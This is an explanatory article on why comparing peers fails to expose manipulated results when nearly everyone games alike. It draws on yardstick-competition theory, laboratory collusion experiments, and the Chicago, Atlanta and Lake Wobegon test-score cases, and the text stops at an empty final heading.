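# When everyone games alike: why comparing peers stops exposing manipulated results

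## How comparing peers exposes gaming, and when it cannot

Peer comparison is a way of checking an actor's reported results against those of similar actors in the same period. Regulators use it for utilities and hospitals, auditors for company accounts, and education officials for test scores. They then look into outliers, the actors whose figures are far from the rest. Statisticians also call the method cross-sectional comparison, because it examines a group at one time rather than following its members over time.

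Peer comparison can detect gaming, which here means raising a measured result without the improvement that the measure should show. The term covers conduct with or without intent to deceive. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets games the test, and so does a school that drops history to drill exam question types, even if everyone there believes the pupils are learning more. Peer comparison works well when gaming is rare. Officials in Georgia, for example, identified suspicious Atlanta classrooms by comparing how often wrong answers had been erased and changed to right ones. The method weakens as more peers game. Under uniform gaming, where nearly all peers game by similar amounts, it shows nothing, because the comparison cancels out whatever the peers share, the same property that makes the method attractive.

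### What a peer group tells a regulator

The theory grew out of the regulation of monopolies. A water company that is the only supplier in its region knows its own costs far better than its regulator does. If the regulator lets it charge whatever it spends, the company has little reason to spend less. If the regulator fixes a price without knowing what efficient supply costs, the price will probably be wrong. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed instead basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

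In the simplest version, described in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003), there are two firms, and each may charge at most the other's unit cost. Because a firm's own costs do not affect its price cap, it keeps any saving it makes and gets no higher price if its costs rise. In Shleifer's model, each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost reduction, even though the regulator never learns what the technology allows. The scheme extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, and Shleifer noted that it resembles how Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals by diagnosis. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) lists further uses in Japanese railways, Norwegian buses and British water supply.

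Holmstrom (1981) argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless". Economists still use this explanation. A peer's result carries information about conditions that both share. A drought raises costs at every water company and a hard exam lowers scores at every school, so subtracting the peers' average removes their effect from the judgement. Magill and Quinzii (2006) describe the standard result that, under certain conditions on how the shocks behave, the peers' average is a sufficient statistic for the common shock, meaning that it holds all the information about the shock that the separate results contain.

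Comparing peers also limits the excuses a firm can make. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, splits each firm's productivity into a part common to the industry and a part specific to the firm. A regulator who looks at one firm alone cannot tell an idle firm in good conditions from a diligent firm in bad ones. The idle firm can therefore blame bad conditions, but that excuse fails when a peer performs well. In the model, the regulator pays a bonus to a firm that outperforms the rest of its industry, and the firms' efforts to outperform each other eliminate the bonus.

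These comparisons all depend on subtraction, which removes whatever the peers have in common, including anything the regulator would want to keep.

### The arithmetic of common gaming

Suppose that actor *i* reports a result *y*ᵢ made up of a baseline *b* that everyone shares, the actor's true merit *m*ᵢ relative to that baseline, and an amount of gaming *g*ᵢ:

*y*ᵢ = *b* + *m*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

Peer comparison subtracts the group's average, written here with a bar:

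*y*ᵢ − *ȳ* = (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*) + (*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)

The baseline has dropped out, which is the benefit that Holmstrom identified. But if every actor games by the same amount, *g*ᵢ equals *ḡ* and the gaming drops out too. If each member of a group with a baseline of 50 adds 20 points by gaming, the group reports exactly the same scores as an honest group with a baseline of 70, with the same spread, ranking and outliers. No test that uses only these scores can tell the two groups apart, however large the sample.

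The method weakens before that point, as a worked example shows. Suppose the true gains on a test in a large group of schools average 0 points, with a standard deviation of 5. (The standard deviation measures spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the schools lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Gaming adds 20 points, four times the standard deviation of the true gains, and schools of high and low merit are equally likely to do it. If a share *p* of the schools games, the group's mean rises to 20*p* and its standard deviation to √(25 + 400*p*(1 − *p*)), because the group now consists of two clusters 20 points apart. A gaming school of average merit is 20(1 − *p*) points above the mean. Dividing this distance by the group's standard deviation gives the distance in standard deviations.

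| Schools gaming | Group mean | Standard deviation | Gaming school of average merit | Honest school of average merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 above the mean | 0.04 below |
| 20 in 100 | 4 | 9.4 | 1.7 above | 0.4 below |
| 50 in 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.9 above | 0.9 below |
| 90 in 100 | 18 | 7.8 | 0.3 above | 2.3 below |
| all | 20 | 5 | 0 | (none left) |

An investigator who flags results more than three standard deviations above the mean catches the typical gaming school only while fewer than about 4 schools in 100 game. A looser rule of two standard deviations fails at about 14 in 100. Both rules therefore fail long before gaming becomes the norm. Early on, gaming weakens the test mostly by widening the spread of results, not by raising the mean. When 20 schools in 100 game, a gaming school's lead over the average has shrunk only from 20 points to 16, but the standard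 deviation has nearly doubled. Statisticians call this masking, because the outliers inflate the standard deviation used to detect them.

When 90 in 100 schools game, the typical gaming school looks ordinary, and an honest school of average merit stands 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, where an inspector would take it for a failing school. Something close to this happened among the banks that set LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, when a bank that reported higher borrowing costs than its rivals drew doubts about its own health. When all the schools game, the standard deviation returns to 5, and the distribution has the same shape as it would if no school gamed, but shifted up by 20 points.

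Actors rarely game by identical amounts, so the model treats each school's gaming as a common amount *G* plus that school's departure from it, *d*ᵢ. Comparing peers can reveal part of *d*ᵢ but nothing about *G*. Investigators who rely on it may well catch the few schools that added 40 points and clear the hundreds that added 20.

The example also implies that gaming can encourage more gaming. As it spreads, each gaming school becomes harder to pick out, and an honest school falls from the middle of the group to the bottom. Both changes give the remaining honest schools more reason to game their results.

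### Medians, percentile cut-offs and rankings

One fix is to replace the mean with the median, the middle value, which a few extreme results barely move. When 20 schools in 100 game, the mean rises by 4 points and the median by only 1.6. The investigator can also measure spread by the median distance from the median, rescaled to match a standard deviation in honest data. With both changes, the typical gaming school is about 2.7 units from the center instead of 1.7, so a rule that flags schools more than two units away catches it again.

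Using the median has a hard limit because the median describes the majority. When 40 of 100 schools game, the median-based distance falls to about 1.2, hardly better than the 1.1 from the mean and standard deviation. At 50, the median lies halfway between the two clusters, and above 50 it falls within the gaming cluster. At 90, it has moved up by 19.3 points, further than the mean, and an honest school looks even stranger against it. Methods that discard extreme values before averaging have the same weakness, since the extreme values in a mostly gamed group are the honest ones.

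Percentile cut-offs fail in another way. A rule that sends inspectors to the top 5 per cent of 1,000 schools flags 50 schools every year. If 10 schools game, the list will include nearly all of them and about 40 honest schools with good results, which is a tolerable start to an investigation. If 500 game, the list holds 50 of them and misses the other 450. If all 1,000 game by the same amount, the list consists of the 50 schools with the largest true gains. The number of flagged schools is 50 in every case, so an official can't use it to tell whether gaming is spreading.

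When all schools game equally, the difference between two schools' results is still the difference in their merit, because the shared 20 points cancel. A parent choosing between two schools, or a ministry paying a bonus to the best tenth, makes the same decision as if no school had gamed. Equal gaming harms those who rely on the level of results, such as a government that claims pupils know more than they used to, or an insurer that pays by how sick patients appear to be. Comparisons stay reliable only while gaming is close to equal. Once the departures *d*ᵢ grow as large as the differences in merit, the ranking partly measures who games hardest.

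### Collusion against a yardstick

Peers can game alike because they agree to, because they face the same incentive, or because they use the same tool. Of these causes, economists have studied agreement most closely. Shleifer, as quoted by Potters and colleagues, named "susceptibility to collusive manipulation" as an important limitation of his own scheme.

Chong and Huet show the mechanism in a model with two firms that face the same conditions, which make production either cheap or expensive. Each firm knows which, and the regulator asks both. A firm can gain by claiming that conditions are expensive when they are cheap, because the regulator then pays it for effort it need not make, but it can never gain from the opposite lie. So if the reports differ, the regulator knows that the firm claiming expensive conditions lied. If they match, the regulator believes them, so two firms that both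 falsely report expensive conditions each make a gain that neither could have made by lying alone. If the regulator fines exposed liars, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would lie while the other stayed honest, but it is not the only equilibrium.

The remedy in the model is to pay a firm whose honest report contradicts the other's. If the payment exceeds what the firm would earn from the joint lie, honesty becomes its best choice whatever the other firm does. But the payment cannot be too large, or it would tempt firms facing expensive conditions to claim cheap ones. When the game repeats indefinitely, Chong and Huet find that rewarding the truthful firm makes collusion harder to sustain, though they concede that a high enough reward may not be realistic. Their second remedy, auctioning the right to serve each region, destabilises collusion among moderately patient firms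 if the franchise runs long enough, but can help very impatient firms collude.

How similar the firms are matters a great deal, but theorists have disagreed about whether similarity helps or hurts the regulator. Without collusion, yardstick competition lets the regulator do as well as if it knew everything when conditions are identical across firms. Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, adds firms that can sign a secret side contract before any of them learns its private information, and that cannot communicate afterwards. Collusion then reduces social welfare only if the firms can commit to paying one another, and the benefit of yardstick competition vanishes as their private information approaches perfect correlation. Tangerås (1999), in the working paper *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition*, points out that Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort had reached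 the opposite result for that limit, with the welfare loss from collusion disappearing. The central assumption in Tangerås's analysis is that firms make their deal before they know their own position, and the mathematics cannot establish whether that timing is typical of real industries.

We also cannot predict from theory how often people would collude, because a game repeated many times has many equilibria, some competitive and some collusive. Potters and colleagues tested this in a laboratory at Tilburg University. Students played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds, each running a local monopoly. In every round, each player picked a unit cost between 0 and 25 and then a price up to the cap. High costs gave the player a private benefit, which represented the comfort of not having to economise and peaked at a cost of 20. The socially best cost was 4.

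Sixteen pairs played under Shleifer's rule, in which each firm's cap equals the other's cost (a discriminatory yardstick, because the caps differ by firm). Thirteen pairs played under a uniform yardstick, in which both caps equal the average of the two costs. A pair that does not collude should settle at a cost of 4 under the discriminatory rule and about 13 under the uniform one, so in theory the discriminatory rule is clearly better. But without collusion, each player earns much less under it, 144 points a round against 353 under the uniform rule. With full collusion at a cost of 20, each earns 400 under either rule.

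Pairs under the discriminatory yardstick had more to gain from collusion, and they colluded more. Almost 60 per cent of their cost choices were at the fully collusive level of 20, compared with about 25 per cent under the uniform yardstick. Both players chose 20 in an average of 27.3 of the 50 rounds under the discriminatory yardstick and 11.3 under the uniform one. Total welfare was 76 per cent of the maximum under the discriminatory yardstick and 88 per cent under the uniform one, whereas theory predicted the opposite ranking, with 100 and 91 per cent. The players colluded tacitly by matching each other's costs, and whoever had the lower cost in one round raised it in the next more than half the time.

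A further figure from the same experiment bears directly on detection. The average gap between the two firms' costs was 1.4 under the discriminatory yardstick, where costs were more inflated, and 2.2 under the uniform yardstick, where they were less so. A regulator who took agreement between peers as a sign of good data would have trusted the worse figures more. (The costs in this experiment were real, only needlessly high, whereas Chong and Huet model false reports. For anyone comparing the two firms the effect is the same.)

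Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, ran a larger set of experiments in Groningen. They let players chat anonymously before each round and varied how similar the firms were. Games lasted at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The collusive cost was 12. In the first part, 132 students played in markets of two firms, one twice the size of the other, under four yardsticks. Both firms chose the collusive cost in 43.4 per cent of cases when the cap was an average weighted by firm size, 56.1 per cent under the discriminatory yardstick, 71.2 per cent when the cap was an unweighted average, and 92.0 per cent when the cap followed the lowest cost in the industry. Under this last, "best-practice" rule, the best performer sets the standard and has no reason to improve. A cost of 12 is also a natural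 choice under that rule for firms that do not collude, so the 92.0 per cent may not all reflect collusion.

The second part, with 423 students, compared the size-weighted uniform yardstick with the discriminatory one across five market structures. Under the uniform yardstick, firms of equal size colluded fully in 64.2 per cent of cases and unequal firms in 45.1 per cent. The gap was widest in markets of three, where equal firms colluded fully 71.7 per cent of the time and firms with shares of a half, a third and a sixth 34.4 per cent. Across both yardsticks, prices were also about 1.5 points lower in the two kinds of unequal three-firm market than in the equal one, a statistically significant difference. Prices in the two kinds of two-firm market were close to each other and to those in the equal three-firm market.

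These results qualify the Tilburg finding. Across all five industry structures, the discriminatory yardstick produced slightly lower prices than the uniform one (9.71 against 10.32, significant only at the 10 per cent level), and the rate of full collusion was the same, 52.8 per cent. The discriminatory yardstick produced higher prices only among pairs of equal firms, the one structure that Potters and colleagues had tested, and that difference was not significant. Which yardstick is safest thus seems to depend on the industry. The finding that similar firms collude more easily looks more robust. In a companion article, *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017) again found that differences in size hinder collusion. They also found that adding equal firms may make collusion easier, more strongly in the laboratory than in theory,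 contrary to the common expectation that large cartels are fragile.

Investigators choose similar peers because they share more conditions, which filters out more noise. The experiments suggest that this also selects the groups most able to coordinate. The evidence is limited because the groups had two or three members, the players were students, and nobody could be fined for colluding. Outside the laboratory, *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo, 2020) reports that US companies in detected cartels were about 60 per cent more likely than others to base chief executives' pay on performance relative to peers, and that they chose more similar peers. The paper's explanation is that a cartel removes the danger that executives will start ruinous price wars to beat the benchmark, so shareholders can use one safely. Although this explanation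 does not involve concealment, the finding means that similarity among peers is no evidence that they act independently.

### Uniformity without agreement

Under Shleifer's rule, a firm cannot raise its own cap by inflating its own cost, so it needs other firms to cooperate. In a 2001 report cited by Potters and colleagues, the Dutch energy regulator said that the rule removes each supplier's individual incentive to manipulate, but that "as a group, the suppliers still have incentives for manipulation or misuse". Most measures lack even the individual safeguard. A school gains from raising its own test scores whatever other schools do. If every school is offered the same reward, each can adopt the same gaming practices without any contact with the others.

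When peers agree to game their results, an investigator can look for messages and records of meetings, and a member might confess for a reward of the kind that Chong and Huet propose. A shared incentive leaves no such evidence, but it is seldom equally strong everywhere. Stakes are high in some states and low in others, and they begin in a particular year, so investigators can use the places and years with low stakes for a comparison that a well-run cartel might not allow.

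Distortions can be most uniform when firms share a tool. If many firms buy the same software or follow the same consultant's template, a fault in it distorts all their figures in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. This requires no collusion or intent to deceive, and a firm may not know that its results are inflated. AI models could act as such a tool, to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. Differences in whether and when firms adopt the tool are useful for detecting the fault, as are supplier updates, which change all customers' figures on a known date.

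In practice the sources mix. Firms that face the same incentive may buy the same tool because of it, and may also talk to each other. It is still worth working out which source dominates, because that indicates where unmanipulated figures might remain.

### Comparisons from outside the group

If every peer's result contains the same gaming, an investigator can expose it only through an outside comparison, which checks the results against something the gaming has not affected. In the model, the investigator needs information about the baseline *b* from a source other than the current results.

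The group's own past results are usually the easiest such source to obtain. The change in the average result from one year to the next is the change in the baseline plus the change in average gaming. For a whole group, a change in average merit counts as a change in the baseline. Suppose scores have moved by 2 points a year for a decade and then jump by 20 in the first year of a bonus scheme. Better teaching could explain the jump, but the improvement would have to be far larger than any in the previous decade. The comparison fails when gaming increases gradually or started before the records did.

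A second population can provide an estimate of how much results would have changed anyway, which past results cannot. If results rise by 20 points among schools that face the bonus and by 3 among similar schools that do not, the shared trend leaves 17 points unexplained. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Its weakness is that it assumes both groups' results would have changed by the same amount without the bonus, which no one can fully check.

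Investigators can also apply a second measure to the same actors. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should also do better on a different mathematics test, especially one that carries no rewards or penalties. If their scores rose because a teacher corrected their answers or because they practised a familiar question format, little or none of the gain will carry over. A larger gain on the first test than on the second is therefore evidence of gaming. This evidence is weaker when the tests cover different topics, because a school might honestly have taught the topics of one and not the other. The second test also has to stay free of rewards and penalties, since schools may start gaming it too if officials begin to reward good results on it.

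A break in the distribution of results can reveal gaming without a second set of data. Where a reward depends on reaching a threshold, such as a pass mark, gaming tends to produce too many results just above it and too few just below, a pattern that honest results rarely show. This pattern is valuable because it can appear even if every actor games, but it appears only if the gaming aims at the threshold. If all schools add a flat 20 points to their scores, the distribution stays smooth.

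Random audit goes at the problem most directly. The auditor chooses cases by lot and examines each one closely enough to establish its true merit, for instance by retesting pupils or reading patients' full records. Choice by lot matters because it removes any reliance on looking unusual. If a share *p* of a large group games and each audit is perfect, one audit misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* audits all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

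1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Audits become more likely to find gaming as it spreads, while peer comparison becomes less likely to expose it. Ten audits have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one case when 1 school in 100 games, an 89 per cent chance when 20 in 100 do, and a 99.9 per cent chance when half do. Over the same range, the typical gaming school in the worked example falls from 3.7 standard deviations above the mean to 0.9. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a case, an auditor needs 299 audits if 1 school in 100 games, but only 5 if half do. Scanning everyone's figures for outliers therefore makes sense when cheating is rare, and closely examining a few schools makes sense when it may be widespread.

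Finding one case of gaming does not show how common it is. If half the schools game, ten audits will typically put the share somewhere between a third and two thirds, and a hundred audits will narrow that to within about 5 points either way. Audits can also miss gaming. If an audit recognises it only with probability *d* when it is present, the chance that *n* audits find at least one case becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of schools that game. With half the schools gaming and *d* at 0.3, ten audits still find a case 80 per cent of the time, down from 99.9 with perfect detection. The serious problem is a *d* near zero, which occurs when the auditor shares the assumptions or tools of those under audit. An auditor who checks a hospital's billing codes with the same software that produced them will find nothing wrong, however many bills they sample.

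## School tests: a few cheating classrooms, and inflation almost everywhere

Chicago's elementary schools in the 1990s were well suited to peer comparison. In each grade, about 20,000 pupils in some 1,000 classrooms took the same multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and only a small minority of teachers seem to have changed the answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt examined every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, looking for classes where a teacher or administrator had altered answer sheets, told pupils the answers or taught from a stolen copy of the exam.

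### Two signs of a cheating classroom

The first sign is a large gain that does not last. If a teacher corrects her pupils' answers, the class average jumps, but the pupils know no more than before, so the following year they gain very little or go backwards (unless the next teacher cheats too). In one suspect class the pupils advanced by 1.7 grade levels in a year, where one is normal, and then lost ground. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain against every other classroom in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combined the ranks:

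SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 5th the next year scores 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

The second sign is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and scores in other years to predict how likely that pupil was to give each answer, then searched every class for the least likely block. They also measured how strongly answers agreed across the class, whether that agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong more often than others with the same total score. They ranked the classes on each of the four measures and added the squared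 ranks.

Either sign can appear without cheating, since a gifted teacher produces large gains and a teacher who spends months on fractions may produce similar answers. Cheating tends to produce both signs together. If they were unrelated, 0.25 per cent of classes would be in the top 5 per cent on both, but a little over 1 per cent were. To estimate how many classrooms cheated, Jacob and Levitt looked at the classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles for suspicious answers, where the two signs were only weakly related. They extended that relationship to the most suspicious classes and counted how many more showed both signs than it predicted. Depending on the cut-offs, they put cheating at 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classrooms on any one test, and at 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four tests pupils sat each year. Their headline figure is 4 to 5 per cent.

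This is better than a plain percentile cut-off, because the number of classes near the top of both lists can grow as cheating spreads. But the method still depends on there being almost no cheating in the middle of the distribution. Jacob and Levitt state this assumption and use the middle to estimate what the top would look like without cheating. If half of Chicago's classrooms had been changing answers, many of them would have been in the middle, and the baseline would have included the pattern the method was meant to find.

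The method also misses a good deal of cheating even when cheating is rare. To test it, Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets. The method caught the change 4 per cent of the time when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and under 60 per cent of the time when they corrected six for half the class. Test scores vary so much from year to year that a weak class given a modest boost often looks ordinary. False alarms were much rarer than misses, and a simulated good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class was labelled a cheat only 2 per cent of the time.

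Jacob and Levitt note in a footnote to *Rotten Apples* that in many classrooms nearly every pupil's answer sheet ended in a long string of the same letter, which suggests that teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils exactly how to. The exam carried no penalty for guessing, so filling in blanks could only raise scores. They call the practice "quite prevalent" but leave it out of their count, partly because a teacher could defend it as test-taking advice and partly because they see it as different in kind from changing wrong answers to right ones. Their estimate that 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms cheated therefore covers only blatant and unusual manipulation, not this milder and more common way of raising scores.

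### The retests

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, asked the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for the district's annual retests. The next year's scores did not yet exist, so they had only the 2002 gains and answer patterns to go on. As Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under close guard. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

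| Classrooms | Number retested | Reading gain, 2001 to 2002 | Change on the reading retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip-off | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

(Some classrooms retook only one subject, and the last row combines reading and mathematics because the group was so small.)

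The most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's worth of progress within weeks, while classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept their gains. Pupils may well try less hard on a retest that doesn't count, but that would have lowered the other groups' scores too. The mathematics results were similar but less stark. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

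The last row is a small random audit of 24 classrooms, drawn only from those the economists had not already picked for another group. If half of them had been inflating scores as heavily as the worst suspects, the group's average would have fallen by about 5 to 8 points, but it fell by 2.3. That is fair evidence against widespread answer-changing in Chicago. We can learn little from it about coaching, because the retest was another version of the same exam and a class drilled in its format would have kept most of the benefit. Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which much of the gain under high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests of the same skills.

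Cheating also followed incentives. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and later made pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. Among classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the grade-repetition rule by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Stronger classrooms, which had little to fear from either rule, showed no significant change. Because the increase was uneven, the investigators still had plenty of honest classrooms for comparison.

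### Erasures in Georgia

Georgia's officials had the physical answer sheets, which Jacob and Levitt lacked. CTB/McGraw-Hill, the state's testing contractor, scanned the sheets from the spring 2009 Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, which pupils in grades 1 to 8 took in reading, English and mathematics. The scanners counted how often someone had erased a wrong answer and marked the right one.

The contractor then compared each class's average with the state's. It flagged a class if its average exceeded

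*μ* + 3*σ*/√*n*

where *μ* is the state's average number of wrong-to-right erasures per pupil in that grade and subject, *σ* is the standard deviation among individual pupils, and *n* is the number of pupils in the class. Dividing by √*n* makes the test equally strict for large and small classes, because the average of a large class varies less by chance. In fourth-grade mathematics the state average was 1.87 and the standard deviation 2.44, so a class of 20 drew a flag at about 3.5 corrected answers per pupil.

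If classes were random samples of the state's pupils, about 1 in 1,000 would cross that line. According to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *GOSA CRCT Analysis Report* (2010), 4 in 100 did. The excess need not all be cheating, since classes are not random samples and some teachers may urge pupils to check their work. The contractor warned that a flag should only prompt a search for other evidence, so the state looked at how flags clustered within schools. Of the 1,857 elementary and middle schools, 80 per cent had fewer than 6 per cent of their classes flagged and were counted as clear. Another 10 per cent raised minimal concern, 6 per cent moderate concern and 4 per cent severe concern. Schools in the severe group had at least a quarter of their classes flagged, and the worst had 89.5 per cent. *Governor's Report Reveals CRCT Analysis*, by Atlanta's public radio station WABE,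 counted 74 schools in the severe group, more than 40 of them in the city's school district.

Kathleen Mathers, who ran the state office, told The Hechinger Report (*In Georgia, test answer erasures triggered criminal probe*) that so many flags in one building "just doesn't happen in nature". The article also reports that more than 15 per cent of public schools in Washington, D.C., had enough flagged classrooms in 2008 to count as severe by Georgia's standard, and that nobody investigated them that year.

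Atlanta first ran its own inquiry. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that investigators hired by a local commission used a different standard to assess the data and found widespread cheating at only 12 schools, compared with the 43 that the state considered most suspicious. The governor then appointed three special investigators, whose report, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde's *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, came out in July 2011. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and identified 178 educators as involved, including 38 principals, according to the report as quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Of those educators, 82 confessed. The misconduct went back as far as 2001. The investigators held more than 2,100 interviews, rechecked the state's erasure analysis and judged it valid (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2011).

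The 44 schools are strong confirmation because confessions and interviews do not depend on the statistics. The other 12 might be false alarms, or schools where nobody talked. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal* reports that investigators found some of the flagged Atlanta classes 20 to 50 standard deviations above the state norm. For a fourth-grade mathematics class of 20, even the lower figure would mean about 13 corrected answers per pupil.

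After the first analysis, the state sent monitors into the schools of severe concern, and many schools had teachers swap classes on test day. The next year, 87 per cent of schools were clear. The *2014 CRCT Erasure Analysis* (Governor's Office of Student Achievement, 2015) shows that the share of flagged classrooms stayed between about 1 and 2 per cent from 2010 to 2014.

### How more cheating would have moved the line

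Georgia calculated its threshold from the answer sheets of everyone who took the test, including classes that cheated, so the threshold rises as cheating spreads. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that the 2009 figures for fourth-grade mathematics contain no cheating, although this can't be quite true. Suppose also that a share of classes, each with 20 pupils, add the same number of corrected answers to every pupil's sheet. A typical cheating class would then average 6.87 erasures per pupil if it added five answers to each sheet, and 3.87 if it added two.

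| Classes cheating | Line if cheats add 5 answers (typical cheating class: 6.87) | Line if cheats add 2 answers (typical cheating class: 3.87) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.59 | 3.53 |
| 20 in 100 | 4.99 | 3.99 |
| 50 in 100 | 6.71 | 4.64 |
| 80 in 100 | 7.99 | 5.19 |
| all | 8.51 | 5.51 |

The rule withstands more widespread cheating than the simple outlier test for whole schools, which loses power once a few schools in 100 game their results. Averaging over 20 pupils removes most of the chance variation, so a class that adds five answers per pupil stays above the line until slightly more than half of all classes do the same. If classes add only two answers per pupil, the typical cheating class falls below the line once about 15 in 100 classes cheat. Once every class cheats, the rule flags about 1 class in 1,000, the same as in a state where none do.

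The table also shows why the choice of peers mattered in Atlanta. Cheating was common in the city's schools but rare across Georgia, so the state's average came overwhelmingly from honest classes. Comparing Atlanta's classes only with one another would have raised the line. If half of them had added two answers per pupil, the line would have been at 4.64, and the typical cheating class would not have been flagged. The choice of peer group alone could produce a gap of that kind, but the newspaper did not explain the local commission's different standard, so this may not be why the commission arrived at 12 schools.

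### Every state above average

In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in Beckley, West Virginia, published a survey he had funded with $11,000 of his own money. He was surprised that pupils in West Virginia kept scoring above the national average. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reported that all fifty states were above that average. According to Education Week (1987), he estimated that 90 per cent of school districts and 70 per cent of pupils were too. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average.

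This result is possible because the "national average" on these tests was the average of an earlier sample of pupils, not of the pupils taking them that year. Publishers gave each new test to a national sample and compared later pupils with that sample's results, called the test's norms, often for years. If scores then rise for any reason, more than half of pupils will be above the old midpoint. For 70 per cent to be above it, scores have to rise by about half a standard deviation, assuming a bell-shaped distribution with an unchanged spread. After such a rise, a state whose pupils were 0.3 standard deviations below the rest of the country would still appear comfortably above average.

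The two sides disagreed about why scores had risen. Cannell charged that publishers had set the norms too low to make their customers look good. Publishers answered that pupils really had improved since the norming year, according to an Education Week (1988) article on a study of southern states that supported Cannell's finding. A third explanation was that schools had got used to the test. When a district gives the same form every spring, teachers can learn what is on it and then teach those topics, in that format, and sometimes those very questions. No one has to alter an answer sheet, and many teachers would describe this as good preparation.

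Comparing peers can't show which of these explanations is right, because all three raise everybody's scores. The problem became visible because the norms were out of date, which accidentally provided a comparison with an earlier period. If publishers had renormed their tests every year against that year's pupils, half of all pupils would have been below the midpoint, some states would have looked weak and others strong, and Cannell would have had nothing surprising to report.

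Cannell repeated the exercise two years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges* reported that all but two states were still above average, and that those two had recently changed tests. This fits the familiarity explanation, since teachers know less about a new test. But a new test usually also comes with new norms, which would lower a state's standing even if familiarity had never raised scores. Separating the two effects requires a test that schools have not been preparing for.

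### Checks against a second test

Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, followed up Cannell's work with such a test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress is a federal exam given to samples of pupils under secure conditions, and schools at the time had nothing to gain from a high score on it. Scores on it had not risen as much as state and district results implied. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, describe the gains as "partially spurious". This partly supports the publishers, since some of the improvement was apparently real. The National Assessment did not yet compare individual states, so this check could show that the country's reported gains were too large, but not which states' gains were inflated.

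Koretz and colleagues then studied individual school districts. Their best-known results come from third graders in a large urban district that put heavy pressure on schools to raise scores. When the district switched from one commercial test to another in the mid-1980s, mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year, then returned to their earlier level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, who scored about half a school year lower on it than earlier pupils had.

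The district's published results showed a fall and then a recovery. Scores on the old test suggest that the recovery was mostly familiarity with the new one. The design is clever because the district's pupils had once done well on the old test, so their low scores on it can't simply mean that it was too hard or a poor match for them. The design can't show how much of the gap between the two tests reflects honest changes in what teachers covered, and the gaps varied a good deal across comparisons. In Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Koretz presented the results as preliminary.

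Phelps (2005), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes that pressure was the cause. He found no evidence that high stakes inflated scores, and argues that artificial gains were larger where stakes were absent. In his analysis, the best predictor of inflation was a state's general performance. Traditionally weak states inflated more on low-stakes tests, whether or not they also ran a high-stakes programme. He also accuses the other side of using an outdated definition of "high stakes" that includes tests whose results were merely publicised.

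Phelps does not deny that scores were inflated, but he disputes the explanation. If he is right and low-stakes tests were inflated too, perhaps because nobody guarded them, a comparison with low-stakes states would show little inflation or even point the wrong way. A second test of the same pupils avoids this problem because it does not require a group of schools with uninflated results.

### Scores just above the pass mark

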